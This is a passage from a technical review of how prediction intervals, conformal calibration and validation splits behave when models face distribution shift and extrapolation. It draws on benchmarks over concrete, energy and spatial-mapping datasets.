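where u² is the sum of the squared multipliers in the unit's past data. The slope example is a single unit with u² = 1, so the flat prior costs 0.005 nats at v = 0.1 and 1.63 at v = 5. Two further terms give the improvement from a better prior. The past data are enough to estimate one of them, but the other depends on how precisely the unit's effect would be known once the future output had arrived.

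Sarkar and colleagues fill this gap with data from other units. They find units whose past data already give at least that much precision, and add random noise to those units' estimates until the precision matches. Because all the effects come from the same distribution, the average over these units can replace the missing term. Adding noise to data to reuse them in this way is a form of "data fission".

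The simulations, each with 1,000 units, measure the excess divergence, in nats, over predictions that use the true prior. The method's tuning threshold is set here to its smallest value.

| Past and future multipliers | Prior tuned for future loss | Prior fitted to past data | No prior, point estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, independent | 0.023 | 0.340 | 0.740 |
| Same distribution, correlated | 0.023 | 0.602 | 1.043 |
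| Different distributions, 10% of units tested twice | 0.021 | 0.505 | 0.882 |
| Different distributions, little past data near the top of the future range | 0.065 | 0.198 | 0.825 |

The tuned prior did best in every row, but the reason is not clear. Sarkar and colleagues say the fitted prior performs particularly poorly under covariate shift, but in these results its excess was 0.50 and 0.20 in the two settings with a shift, compared with 0.34 to 0.60 in the settings without one.

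A fitted prior can be suboptimal because maximum likelihood mainly fits the features of the prior that affect past outputs. Small errors in other features may make predictions much worse when v is large. A fitted prior that was exactly right, however, would be optimal for every future input. The candidates in these simulations included the true distribution, so an excess of half a nat is surprisingly large with 1,000 units. Something other than the choice of criterion, perhaps the fitting algorithm, may have contributed.

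The method's theory also assumes that past multipliers occur throughout the range of future ones, because otherwise there may be no units precise enough to borrow from. In the third row of the table, the method still worked well even though about 8 per cent of the future multipliers exceed any single past one. In the fourth row, raising the threshold to its largest value increased the excess to 0.368, higher than the fitted prior's. An engineer with one supplier and no old specimens could not use the method.

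### Priors learned from other datasets

Related datasets are more useful if they cover inputs that the current one lacks. An engineer who has tracked the strength of earlier recipes for a year can learn how strength at 28 days relates to strength at a year, and apply that to a new recipe.

Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, build a Gaussian process prior in this way. They note that most standard kernels depend only on the distance between inputs and are poorly suited to extrapolation. They instead treat each earlier dataset as one random function drawn from the prior. The average of these functions at each input becomes the prior mean, and their covariance across inputs becomes the kernel. When the datasets have observations at different inputs, an algorithm alternates between estimating the missing values and updating the mean and covariance.

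Suppose that strengths across earlier recipes averaged 35 MPa at 28 days and 45 MPa at one year, with standard deviations of 8 and 10 MPa and a correlation of 0.9. If a new recipe reaches 43 MPa at 28 days, the learned prior predicts 54 MPa at one year, with a standard deviation of 4.4 MPa. The predicted strength rises after 28 days, where the new recipe has no data, because the earlier recipes gained strength over that period.

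On atmospheric data from Mauna Loa, the learned prior captured the seasonal cycle and the upward trend, and its typical error was 21 per cent lower than that of an expert-designed kernel. Lin and colleagues also report that it consistently beat a transformer-based method at predicting how the training of machine-learning models would continue, given the first few epochs. In both cases, past data contained examples of the kind of continuation the model had to predict.

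The first version of Lin and colleagues' method failed in much the same way as the zero estimate of the slope. It learned covariances at a set of reference inputs and interpolated between them. Far from every reference input, the interpolation weights fell to zero and so did the function's variance, which meant the model's uncertainty was lowest where it had no information. They corrected this by learning only the differences from a standard kernel. These differences fade far from the reference inputs, so the prediction returns to that of the standard kernel, whose signal variance and length-scale someone still has to choose.

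Too few earlier datasets can also remove uncertainty. A covariance calculated from five recipes allows a new recipe to differ from their average in at most four independent ways. If the model included neither noise nor the standard kernel, four exact measurements at suitable ages would leave no uncertainty at any other age, including a year. That certainty would come from the small number of earlier recipes, and a sixth recipe might harden quite differently.

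## Why do intervals calibrated on familiar data become too narrow further out?

Conformal prediction sets the width of prediction intervals from a model's errors on held-out data. It works with any model, and its intervals provably cover at least the stated share of new cases if the held-out and new cases are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a set of young concrete specimens followed by an old one is not.

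### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Divide the labelled data into a training part and a calibration part, and fit the model to the training part only.
2. Compute the model's absolute error on each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these errors and take the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted share of misses. Call this error q.
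4. For each new input, report the model's prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration specimens and a 90 per cent target, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 8 MPa, every new prediction gets an interval of ±8 MPa.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) give a short proof of coverage in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. If the new specimen's unknown error and the 99 calibration errors are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, it is no larger than q and the interval covers the true strength. The proof uses exchangeability only to establish that all ranks are equally likely. It holds however bad the model is, because a bad model has a large q.

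For a 95 per cent target, the method needs at least 19 calibration examples. With 18, k would be 19, but there would be no 19th error, so the interval would have to be infinite.

### What the error quantile leaves out

A model's typical error on year-old specimens could be no larger than on specimens up to 28 days old, or it could be three times as large. The calibration set contains only the younger specimens, so the calibration errors and q are identical in both cases, and the engineer cannot use them to tell which case applies. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, 95 per cent intervals keep their coverage in the first case but cover only 49 per cent of year-old specimens in the second.

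A change in inputs does not by itself make calibrated intervals too narrow. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a predictor whose absolute error is exactly one at every input. A calibrated interval of ±1 still covers the true value however far the inputs move.

Actual errors tend to grow further out. Volkov and colleagues report results for nominal 90 per cent intervals around predictions of the tensile strength of steel. They used conformalised quantile regression, which predicts a lower and an upper quantile of the output and then widens that band by an amount learned from errors on the calibration data.

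| Held out for testing | Coverage | Mean width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole steel grades | 83.1% | 357 |
| Whole steel families | 76.1% | 385 |
| Whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 |

The intervals for new sources were only 9 per cent wider than those for random records, and they missed most of the true values. A new source may differ in its measurement practices as well as its alloys, so this result probably reflects both covariate and conditional shift.

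Calibration errors can be informative about extrapolation if the calibration predictions themselves extrapolate. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which fits formulas for how a model's loss falls with more compute and data, sorts its training runs along the axis of extrapolation and collects calibration errors along it.

### Weighted intervals, and why some are infinite

Where source and target overlap, Tibshirani and colleagues correct the error quantile with the density ratio w. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each calibration error an equal share, with one more share for the new case. The weighted version gives calibration error i the share

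w(Xᵢ) / [Σⱼ w(Xⱼ) + w(x)],

where x is the new input and the sum runs over the calibration inputs. The new case's own share, w(x) / [Σⱼ w(Xⱼ) + w(x)], sits at infinity because its error is unknown. The half-width is then the smallest value at or below which the errors hold a total share of at least 1 − α.

If the new case's own share of the total weight exceeds α, the calibration errors' shares add up to less than the required 1 − α, and the interval is infinite. At the 95 per cent level, this happens when w(x) is more than one-nineteenth of the summed calibration weights. With 100 calibration examples whose weights average 1, an input six times as likely under the target as under the source gets an infinite interval. Under the hard cut at 28 days, every calibration specimen has a true weight of zero, so any older specimen has all the weight and its interval is infinite. Researchers call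 this abstention. An infinite interval is useless as a forecast, but the calibration data cannot justify a narrower one.

Weighted intervals have the same guarantee as ordinary ones if the weights use the true ratio, the relation of output to input is unchanged, and the source covers the target. Tibshirani and colleagues checked this on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, resampling the test data to favour some conditions over others. Across 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90 per cent intervals covered 90.2 per cent of unshifted cases and 82.2 per cent of shifted ones. Weighting raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8 per cent with the true ratio and 91.0 per cent with an estimated one. It also made coverage vary more from split to split. The smaller effective sample explains the extra variation, since unweighted intervals calibrated on a sample of that size varied just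 as much.

The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and a practitioner has only one. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies the coverage that a given set delivers and shows how pessimistic some bounds on it are. In one example, the density ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. The region must be tiny for the ratio to average 1, so the effective sample size is still roughly 80 per cent of the full one. A bound scaled by the largest ratio is nevertheless as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

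### Twelve methods on seven datasets

The most direct evidence on extrapolation comes from the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, which compared 12 ways of producing 95 per cent intervals on seven engineering datasets under no shift, soft shift and hard shift. With no shift, the source data are split at random. Under soft shift, source and target overlap but the target favours one end of the range, as when old concrete is rare in the source. Under hard shift, the source contains little or no data from the target regime.

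The table covers the hard shifts. Its third column gives the median growth in typical error across the 11 methods that always return a finite interval. The last column is calculated from that growth rather than measured in the benchmark. It gives the coverage a fixed-width 95 per cent interval would have if errors grew by that factor and stayed normally distributed around zero.

| Dataset and output | Source → target | Growth in error | Calculated coverage |
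|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete: strength | Up to 28 days → older | 3.6× | 41% |
| Energy: a building's heating load | Glazing up to 25% → 40% | 5.6× | 27% |
| CCPP: power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours → hottest 25% | 1.4× | 84% |
| Yacht: hull resistance | Froude number (a scaled speed) up to 0.35 → higher | 70× | 2% |
| Naval: turbine compressor decay | Up to 21 knots → 24 to 27 knots | 14× | 11% |
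| C-MAPSS: remaining engine life | Compressor faults → compressor and fan faults | 1.4× | 84% |
| Air Quality: carbon monoxide | Before December → from December | 2× | 67% |

Lawal and colleagues tuned each method on source data only and repeated every configuration with five random seeds. These coverages are averages over the seven datasets.

| Method | What sets the width | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift |
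|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Distance from the data, through the kernel | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Bayesian neural network | Spread over plausible weights, plus predicted noise | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread when random units are off, plus predicted noise | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement among five networks, plus predicted noise | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
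| NGBoost | Boosted trees that predict a mean and a spread | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Quantile forest | Training outputs in the same leaves | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| LightGBM quantile | Boosted trees that predict quantiles | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Quantile network | A network that predicts quantiles | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Split conformal | One error quantile for all inputs | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | LightGBM quantiles, widened by calibration | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
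| Conformal Gaussian process | Gaussian process width, rescaled by calibration | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Weighted conformalised quantile regression | The same quantiles, with weighted calibration | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88, where it answers |

Without a shift, the four conformal methods had coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset, consistent with their theoretical guarantee. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that return an interval for every input had average coverage between 0.40 and 0.75.

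Under soft shift, average coverage looks tolerable, but most methods covered 0.05 to 0.10 less in their worst subgroup. Split conformal, for example, covered 0.89 on average and 0.79 in its worst subgroup. On Concrete, Yacht and Naval, the subgroups are bands of age or speed, so the average overstates coverage where an engineer has the fewest data.

The hard-shift column does not support a ranking of the methods. The conformal Gaussian process averaged 0.75, but it covered every target point on Concrete and only 32 per cent on Yacht. No method had the best interval score on more than two of the seven datasets, and a statistical test found no systematic difference between the methods' ranks (p = 0.63), although the test has little power with so few datasets.

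### Extrapolation and conditional shift

On the five datasets where the target inputs lie beyond the source range, the 11 methods' intervals contained 46% of the true values on average, with individual results ranging from 0% to 100%. On C-MAPSS and Air Quality, where the source and target inputs overlap but the relationship between input and output changes, the intervals contained 81%.

The two examples happened to be mild, so they don't show that conditional shift is safer. Typical errors grew 1.4-fold and twofold in those examples, compared with 70-fold on Yacht. Across all methods and datasets, coverage tended to fall more where point error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

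Conditional shift is also harder to notice. On the Air Quality dataset, intervals from a Gaussian process covered 0.69 to 0.74 of readings in each month from December to March, and those from conformalised quantile regression covered 0.86 to 0.93. The same fitted models had covered 0.93 to 0.97 on held-out hours from before December. Coverage dropped at the start of winter and stayed low, so a check on the preceding months would have given no warning. The Gaussian process methods performed worst on this dataset, probably because the winter readings lay close to earlier ones and a Gaussian process widens its intervals only with distance from the training data.

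### Trees, Gaussian processes and ensembles

Each family of models failed differently under extrapolation, for example on the Energy dataset. The source contains buildings with glazing up to 25 per cent, and the target has the same kinds of building at 40 per cent. More glazing raises the heating load, which averages 25.4 kWh/m² in the target.

A decision tree divides the inputs by thresholds and predicts one value for each region, or leaf. Its highest threshold on glazing must lie below 25 per cent, so a building with 40 per cent glazing falls in the same leaf as one with 25. The quantile forest and conformalised quantile regression both predicted an average of 22.8 kWh/m² for the target, the value they had learned at 25 per cent. Their intervals came from the same leaves and stayed equally narrow. Coverage for the tree-based methods that always answer was between 2 and 4 per cent, far below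 the 27 per cent calculated above, because the errors were no longer centred on zero and nearly every prediction was too low. Calibration can't fix this, since its correction was estimated from data where the band was in the right place. On Yacht, where resistance climbs steeply with speed, all of these methods had zero coverage.

The tree methods had some of the smallest point errors under hard shift. A tree's prediction stays constant outside the training range, so it is wrong by however far the true value has moved, whereas ReLU networks continue along their last slope and can overshoot badly. The deep ensemble did well on Energy, predicting 24.5, but its typical error over all seven datasets was twice that of split conformal. A practitioner might therefore reasonably prefer trees for the predictions and still distrust the intervals around them.

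Away from the data, a Gaussian process returns to its prior and its intervals widen. On Energy, its prediction moved back towards the prior mean, to 21.9, which was further from the truth than the trees' predictions. The wider intervals are why the Gaussian process methods had the highest coverage under hard shift, but they can be too wide to be useful. On Naval, a Gaussian process with the default kernel covered every target point with intervals twice as wide as the entire range of the output.

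Deep ensembles widen their intervals when their members disagree. Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between interval width and error size across datasets was 0.65, so wider intervals were a fairly good indicator of larger errors. But coverage was only 0.60, because the widths grew too little. The same correlation was about 0.22 for the two tree-based quantile methods and near zero for split conformal, whose width never changes. Multiplying all the widths by some factor could therefore correct the ensemble's intervals in a way that it couldn't correct the trees'. Lawal and colleagues didn't test whether that factor could be estimated from source data.

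Disagreement between models can widen intervals only if more than one model keeps substantial weight after fitting. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* retains up to 24 formulas that fit the data and widens intervals where their predictions diverge. Weighting the formulas by how well the data supported them put nearly all the weight on one, which left almost no disagreement. The method therefore flattens the weights until the effective number of formulas is about eight. This substantially improved coverage under extrapolation and preserved it in distribution, though the flattening is a practical choice that doesn't follow from the data.

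### What tuning on source data achieved

For most methods, Lawal and colleagues tried eight configurations, always including the default, and kept the one with the best interval score on held-out source data. They then compared how much it improved on the default in validation and on test data. The comparison covered 280 cases, with eight methods run on seven datasets using five seeds.

The rank correlation between the two improvements was 0.33 without a shift, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. The tuned configuration beat the default in 59 per cent of cases without a shift, 58 per cent under soft shift and 49 per cent under hard shift. Choosing by validation under hard shift was therefore about as good as choosing at random between the default and tuned settings.

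The average hides large effects in both directions. The Gaussian process had three candidate kernels: the squared exponential, which was the default and assumes very smooth functions, and two from the Matérn family, which allow rougher ones. Source validation mostly preferred Matérn kernels. This is what the choice did to coverage under hard shift:

| Dataset and method | Default kernel | Kernel chosen by validation |
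|---|---|---|
| Naval, Gaussian process | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Naval, conformal Gaussian process | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Energy, Gaussian process | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Energy, conformal Gaussian process | 0.25 | 0.72 |

The conformal version's interval score worsened by 419 per cent on Naval and improved by 60 per cent on Energy. The kernels differ in how fast correlation fades with distance, and this difference matters most beyond the data.

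This finding concerns interval quality, so it complements the squared-error evidence from Nagarsekar and colleagues, in which validation still ranked models usefully under some shifts. The 280 cases also come from only seven datasets, and a pooled correlation near zero could occur even if tuning reliably helps on some datasets and reliably hurts on others. Without target labels, a practitioner would not know whether tuning would help or hurt on their dataset.

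### When the weighted method declines to answer

Weighted conformalised quantile regression was the only method that could abstain. Under hard shift it abstained on 85 per cent of target points on average, and on 98 per cent in the five extrapolation datasets. Abstaining is the right response when the calibration data carry no information about an input, but the method does not do so reliably. On Concrete it gave intervals for about eight old specimens per run, and only 67 per cent of those intervals contained the true value.

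Abstention was also common under soft shift, where weighting is valid in principle. The method abstained on 76 per cent of points on Yacht, 54 per cent on Energy and 26 per cent on Concrete, where the effective sample sizes were 7, 12 and 38 respectively. It abstained on at most 1 per cent of points on the four datasets with effective sample sizes above 120. On the six datasets with a known density ratio, it abstained on 28 per cent of points with the exact ratio and 26 per cent with the estimated one, so more accurate weights would not have reduced abstention.

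The method can still abstain when the effective sample size is large. On Naval under hard shift, the effective sample size was 86, and the method abstained everywhere. The effective sample size describes only the calibration weights, but abstention also depends on the weight of the new point.

Under conditional shift, the method gave intervals for 63 per cent of points on C-MAPSS and 32 per cent on Air Quality, and these intervals contained the true value 97 and 95 per cent of the time, respectively. Those are good results, but such coverage isn't guaranteed when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. The coverage figures also exclude the points for which the method gave no interval, so they can't be compared directly with those of methods that give an interval for every point.

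### Rows or whole engines

Calibration can fail even without a planned shift. In C-MAPSS, each engine contributes many rows, one per operating cycle. Lawal and colleagues normally assigned each engine's rows entirely to either training or calibration. When they instead drew calibration rows at random, rows from the same engine ended up in both sets. The model had already trained on those engines, so its calibration errors were smaller than its errors on new engines.

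With split conformal prediction, coverage of new engines fell from 0.96 to 0.90 overall and from 0.90 to 0.78 in the worst band of remaining life. The intervals also became 24 per cent narrower, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone checking them on familiar engines.

A simulation by Volkov and colleagues suggests how severe the effect can be. They generated 1,636 observations in 12 groups, each with its own typical inputs and its own offset in the output, and calibrated nominal 90 per cent intervals for a ridge regression. Coverage was 90.6 per cent when they held out observations at random, but averaged 54.3 per cent when they held out two random groups, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points between runs. Only some pairs of groups resembled the rest.

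The benchmark by Lawal and colleagues has limits that affect how far its results generalize. Each dataset has one shift variable and one threshold, so the hard-shift averages depend on where those thresholds were set. Three of the datasets come from simulators and one from a towing tank; only Air Quality is a real deployment over time. The hyperparameter searches were short, training sets had at most 3,000 rows, and all intervals were at the 95 per cent level. A larger search might change individual results, but it would still use only source data. The main conclusions were the same with default settings, where average hard-shift coverage ranged from 0.37 to 0.73.

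### Directions that the training inputs leave undetermined

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that accurate Bayesian averaging can make a neural network's predictions worse on unfamiliar inputs. In theory, Bayesian networks should handle such inputs well, because they average predictions over all the weights that are plausible given the data, so weights that the data leave undetermined should show up as uncertainty. On heavily pixelated photographs, a Bayesian network had an accuracy of 44 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for a single conventionally trained network. On unaltered photographs the Bayesian network was better by more than five percentage points, so ordinary validation would have selected it.

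The corner pixels of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, show how noise can affect a Bayesian network more than a conventional one. These pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The weights attached to them are therefore always multiplied by zero, so the data give no information about them and their posterior is the same as their prior. Conventional training includes a penalty that pulls such weights to zero, whereas Bayesian averaging draws them at random from the prior. If noise then brightens the corners of a new image, it has no effect on the conventional network's output, but the Bayesian network multiplies it by random numbers.

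In a linear model, positive and negative random weights cancel on average, which is why Bayesian linear regression and Gaussian processes largely avoid the problem. They don't cancel in a network with ReLU units. Suppose the rest of the image gives a unit an input of 1, and a corner pixel with value 3 has a weight drawn from a standard normal distribution. The unit's average input is still 1, but its average output is about 1.76, because the unit sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

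The same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs is constant across the training data. Deep ensembles mostly avoid this because each member is a conventionally trained network.

Setting undetermined weights to zero is an assumption about the target. In the earlier slope example, a prior that fixed the slope at zero gave a badly overconfident interval, because the slope did matter further out. Zero is the right value for the weights on corner pixels, because those pixels have no bearing on which digit someone wrote. We can't tell from the training data which of these situations we are in.

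Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This prior improved accuracy under most shifts and made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles, though not on images with altered contrast. It would be a poor choice for an engineer whose training specimens all cured at one humidity and whose new specimens cured at others. The experiments mainly measured accuracy, and they used small networks because accurate sampling takes a lot of computation. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that the same sampling method can become overconfident on out-of-distribution data when networks are wide. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a prior that depends on the new input, so that uncertainty rises far from the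 training data. It reports better calibration under shift, but fitting the method requires shifted inputs as well as source data.

### Classifiers that become overconfident, and some that do not

Much of the earlier evidence concerns classifiers, which output a probability for each class instead of an interval. The usual measure of their calibration is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by a constant chosen on validation data. A constant above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

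In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of such methods under shift. They applied 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities to the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In Criteo, a dataset of ad clicks, they replaced growing shares of the categorical inputs with random values. The table gives the upper quartile of calibration error across each dataset's shifted versions, so a quarter of the versions had a larger error.

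| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated predictions on unshifted test data. On shifted data, it helped with images, but less than ensembles, and on Criteo it was worse than no correction. Ensembles were the best overall, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Results for ensembles were less encouraging in the later benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, perhaps because blurring a photograph usually leaves more usable information than moving an input outside the training range.

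Temperature scaling has the same weakness in newer models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models on satellite images. Temperature scaling on clear images barely changed one model's calibration error under heavy simulated cloud, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped somewhat, and replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under the heaviest cloud, with similar accuracy.

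What has changed is that networks no longer always start out overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that recent image models such as ConvNeXt and EVA are underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt had a calibration error of 0.094 on ImageNet, compared with 0.038 for an older and less accurate vision transformer. As distortions became more severe, the recent models' calibration improved. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, and in these models that offset the initial underconfidence. (The pattern may not hold for specialised data: on four biomedical datasets, calibration depended more on the type of architecture than on its generation.)

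Calibrating on familiar data can be harmful when a model starts out underconfident. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary ImageNet images from 0.094 to 0.016 by making it more confident. At the two most severe levels of distortion, the same procedure increased EVA's calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034, probably because it had removed the underconfidence that would have compensated for the shift.

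## How can a validation split be built to match the distance to deployment?

A random split tests a model on new rows, but deployment usually involves a whole new group of rows, such as those from a new patient, hospital, family of molecules or later year. Baygin and colleagues therefore advise deciding what will be new in deployment before choosing the number of folds, and then holding out whole units of that kind.

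### What will be new?

A grouped split puts all the rows from one patient, machine or site on the same side. Baygin and colleagues give the example of EEG recordings, which researchers cut into short stretches called epochs. A study with 600 epochs from 30 people contains only 30 independent examples of a person. A random split of the epochs leaves part of nearly everyone's recording in the training set, so the score is a poor guide to performance on new patients, just as calibration on random rows was a poor guide to calibration on new engines.

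Other splits imitate other kinds of novelty:

| New in deployment | Split | What the practitioner holds out | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or machine | Grouped | Every row from some patients | Hospital, equipment, period |
| Hospital or measuring site | Grouped by site | Every row from some sites | Period |
| Later year | Forward in time | Every row after a cut-off date | Sites and patients that recur |
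| Region | Spatially blocked | Every point in some blocks of a map | Climates and soils that recur elsewhere |
| Molecule family | Scaffold | Every compound with certain core structures | Side groups, laboratory methods |

The last column matters because deployment often differs from the training data in several ways at once. If a hospital will start using a model next year, and none of its patients are in the data, the split closest to deployment uses the early years of some hospitals for training and the later years of other hospitals for validation.

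A molecule's scaffold is its ring systems and the chains that link them. Changing one atom in a ring creates a new scaffold, so two nearly identical compounds can end up on opposite sides of a scaffold split. For chemists looking for extreme properties rather than new structures, *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) holds out the molecules whose property values are rarest in the dataset.

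Splitting by the right unit, such as hospital or time period, makes the validation data differ from the training data in the same way that deployment data will, but not necessarily by the same amount. Two hospitals may differ slightly or enormously, and a split by time can place the validation data one year after the training data or five.

### The dispute over spatial blocks

Mapmakers have argued most about how to build such a split. They train a model on measurements at scattered points and use it to predict everywhere else. Nearby places tend to be similar, so when the measurements are clustered, a random split puts most held-out points next to a training point. Spatial blocking prevents this by holding out whole blocks of the map. Buffered leave-one-out validation holds out one point at a time and drops every training point within a set radius of it.

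The choice of split can greatly change how accurate a map appears. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, cite a global map of soil nematodes (microscopic worms) that explained 46 per cent of the variance under random cross-validation and 19 per cent under spatial cross-validation.

The lower figure may not be the more accurate one, as Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) showed in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They took an existing map of forest biomass for a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon basin and treated it as the truth. They drew 500 grid cells, trained a random forest on them, and compared its predictions with the whole map to get the true error. They did this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

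Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the cells were evenly spaced or randomly scattered, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated the error under all three patterns, and buffering did so severely.

With 500 random points in an area of that size, the average place on the map is roughly 28 km from the nearest training point. Wadoux and colleagues followed earlier practice and used an exclusion radius of 350 km, so buffered validation tested predictions at more than twelve times that distance.

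A recommended alternative is a probability sample, in which new measurements are collected at places chosen at random, with known probabilities, from the whole deployment area. This gives an unbiased estimate no matter how strongly neighbouring places resemble each other. It is the best option where it is possible, but it requires labels from deployment, which can't yet be collected for next year's patients or for compounds that haven't been made.

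### Matching distances

In *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) proposed that the held-out points should be as far from the training data as the deployment points are, and no further.

Suppose the training points lie at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and the deployment points at 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. The nearest training point is always 9, so the distances are 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. A practitioner can imitate most of these by holding out the point at 9 and training only on points far enough away:

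| Deployment point | Distance to training data | Training points that reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0 to 6 |
| 14 | 5 | 0 to 4 |
| 16 | 7 | 0 to 2 |
| 18 | 9 | 0 alone |
| 20 | 11 | None |

If the model needs at least five training points, a split can achieve a distance of at most 5. No split can achieve a distance of 11, because the training points span only 9 units.

With hundreds of points in two dimensions, matching the distances requires an algorithm. *Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST* (Milà, 2026), a guide to a software package for mapmakers, describes the original method. The method starts from leave-one-out validation and compares two cumulative curves. One gives the share of deployment points with a training point within distance r, and the other gives the same share for held-out points. Wherever the held-out share is higher, the algorithm drops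 training points near the held-out point until the curves agree. It drops them only for that run and still holds each of them out in a run of its own.

The guide applies this to air-pollution measurements from 124 stations in Spain, which are concentrated in a few regions. The algorithm dropped an average of about four of the other 123 stations per run, and at most 18. Even so, the typical error rose from 2.89 to 3.25 micrograms per cubic metre, and the share of variance explained fell from 35 to 19 per cent. For temperature, measured at 195 well-spread stations, the error rose only from 0.86 to 0.88 °C. There is no full map of the real values to check against, so the example shows how much the estimate can change but not which estimate is right.

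Fitting one model per point takes too long for large datasets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, replaced single points with k folds:

1. Compute the distance from each deployment point to its nearest training point.
2. Test whether the training points are more clustered than these distances would suggest. If they are not, use random folds and stop.
3. Group the training points by location into q clusters, and combine the clusters into k folds in a way that puts neighbouring clusters in different folds. Do this for up to 100 values of q, from k to the number of points.
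4. For each candidate, compute the distance from each held-out point to the nearest point in the other folds.
5. Keep the candidate whose held-out distances best match the deployment distances.

A small q gives large solid blocks and long distances, while a large q gives something close to a random split. The measure of the match is the Wasserstein statistic,

W = ∫ |G_held-out(r) − G_deployment(r)| dr,

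where each G is a cumulative curve of distances. W is the area between the two curves, and lower is better.

For the points on the line, every held-out distance is 1 under leave-one-out validation, and W is 6. Five folds of two neighbouring points give distances of 1 and 2, and W is 5.8. Two folds, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, give distances from 1 to 5, and W is 4. The algorithm would choose these two folds if k were 2, but the match would still be poor. No split that keeps five training points can bring W below 2.4, because its held-out distances cannot exceed 5.

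### How well matching works

Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues tested distance-matched folds on an artificial map of the Iberian Peninsula, computed from climate variables so that they knew the true value everywhere. They drew 100 training points in five patterns, from regular to strongly clustered, and repeated each 100 times. Distance-matched folds gave fairly reliable error estimates under every pattern. Random folds gave unreliable estimates for clustered points, and ordinary spatial folds mostly overstated the error. With 4,000 clustered points, making the distance-matched folds and fitting the models took 1.2 minutes instead of 4.8 days.

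They then kept all the candidate splits, good and bad, and found that a better match meant a better estimate. W explained between 60 and 73 per cent of the variance in the estimates' error, depending on the accuracy measure. In a second simulation, with 5,000 points on a biomass map of Europe, W explained only 28 per cent, and the estimates from the matched folds were too optimistic when the points were strongly clustered.

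Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer replied to Wadoux and colleagues by rerunning the Amazon experiment with random, biased and clustered samples, and adding a case in which the model had to predict for a new region. Distance-matched folds gave reliable estimates for the three sample types. For the new region, every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, including the distance-matched folds.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that random folds suit evenly spread samples but overstate the accuracy of a model trained on clustered ones, and that a probability sample is better than any kind of cross-validation. Wadoux and colleagues saw no way to separate the held-out points without forcing the model to extrapolate. The reply, which seems right if incomplete, is that forced extrapolation is a fault only if deployment involves less extrapolation.

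This approach still doesn't solve the hardest case. In the new region, as with the deployment point at 20, the training data may contain no points far enough apart to match the distance to deployment.

For such cases, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer advise predicting only within the "area of applicability", the places that differ from the training data no more than the held-out points did. Cross-validation estimates were closer to the true error inside that area.

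### Choosing a molecular split

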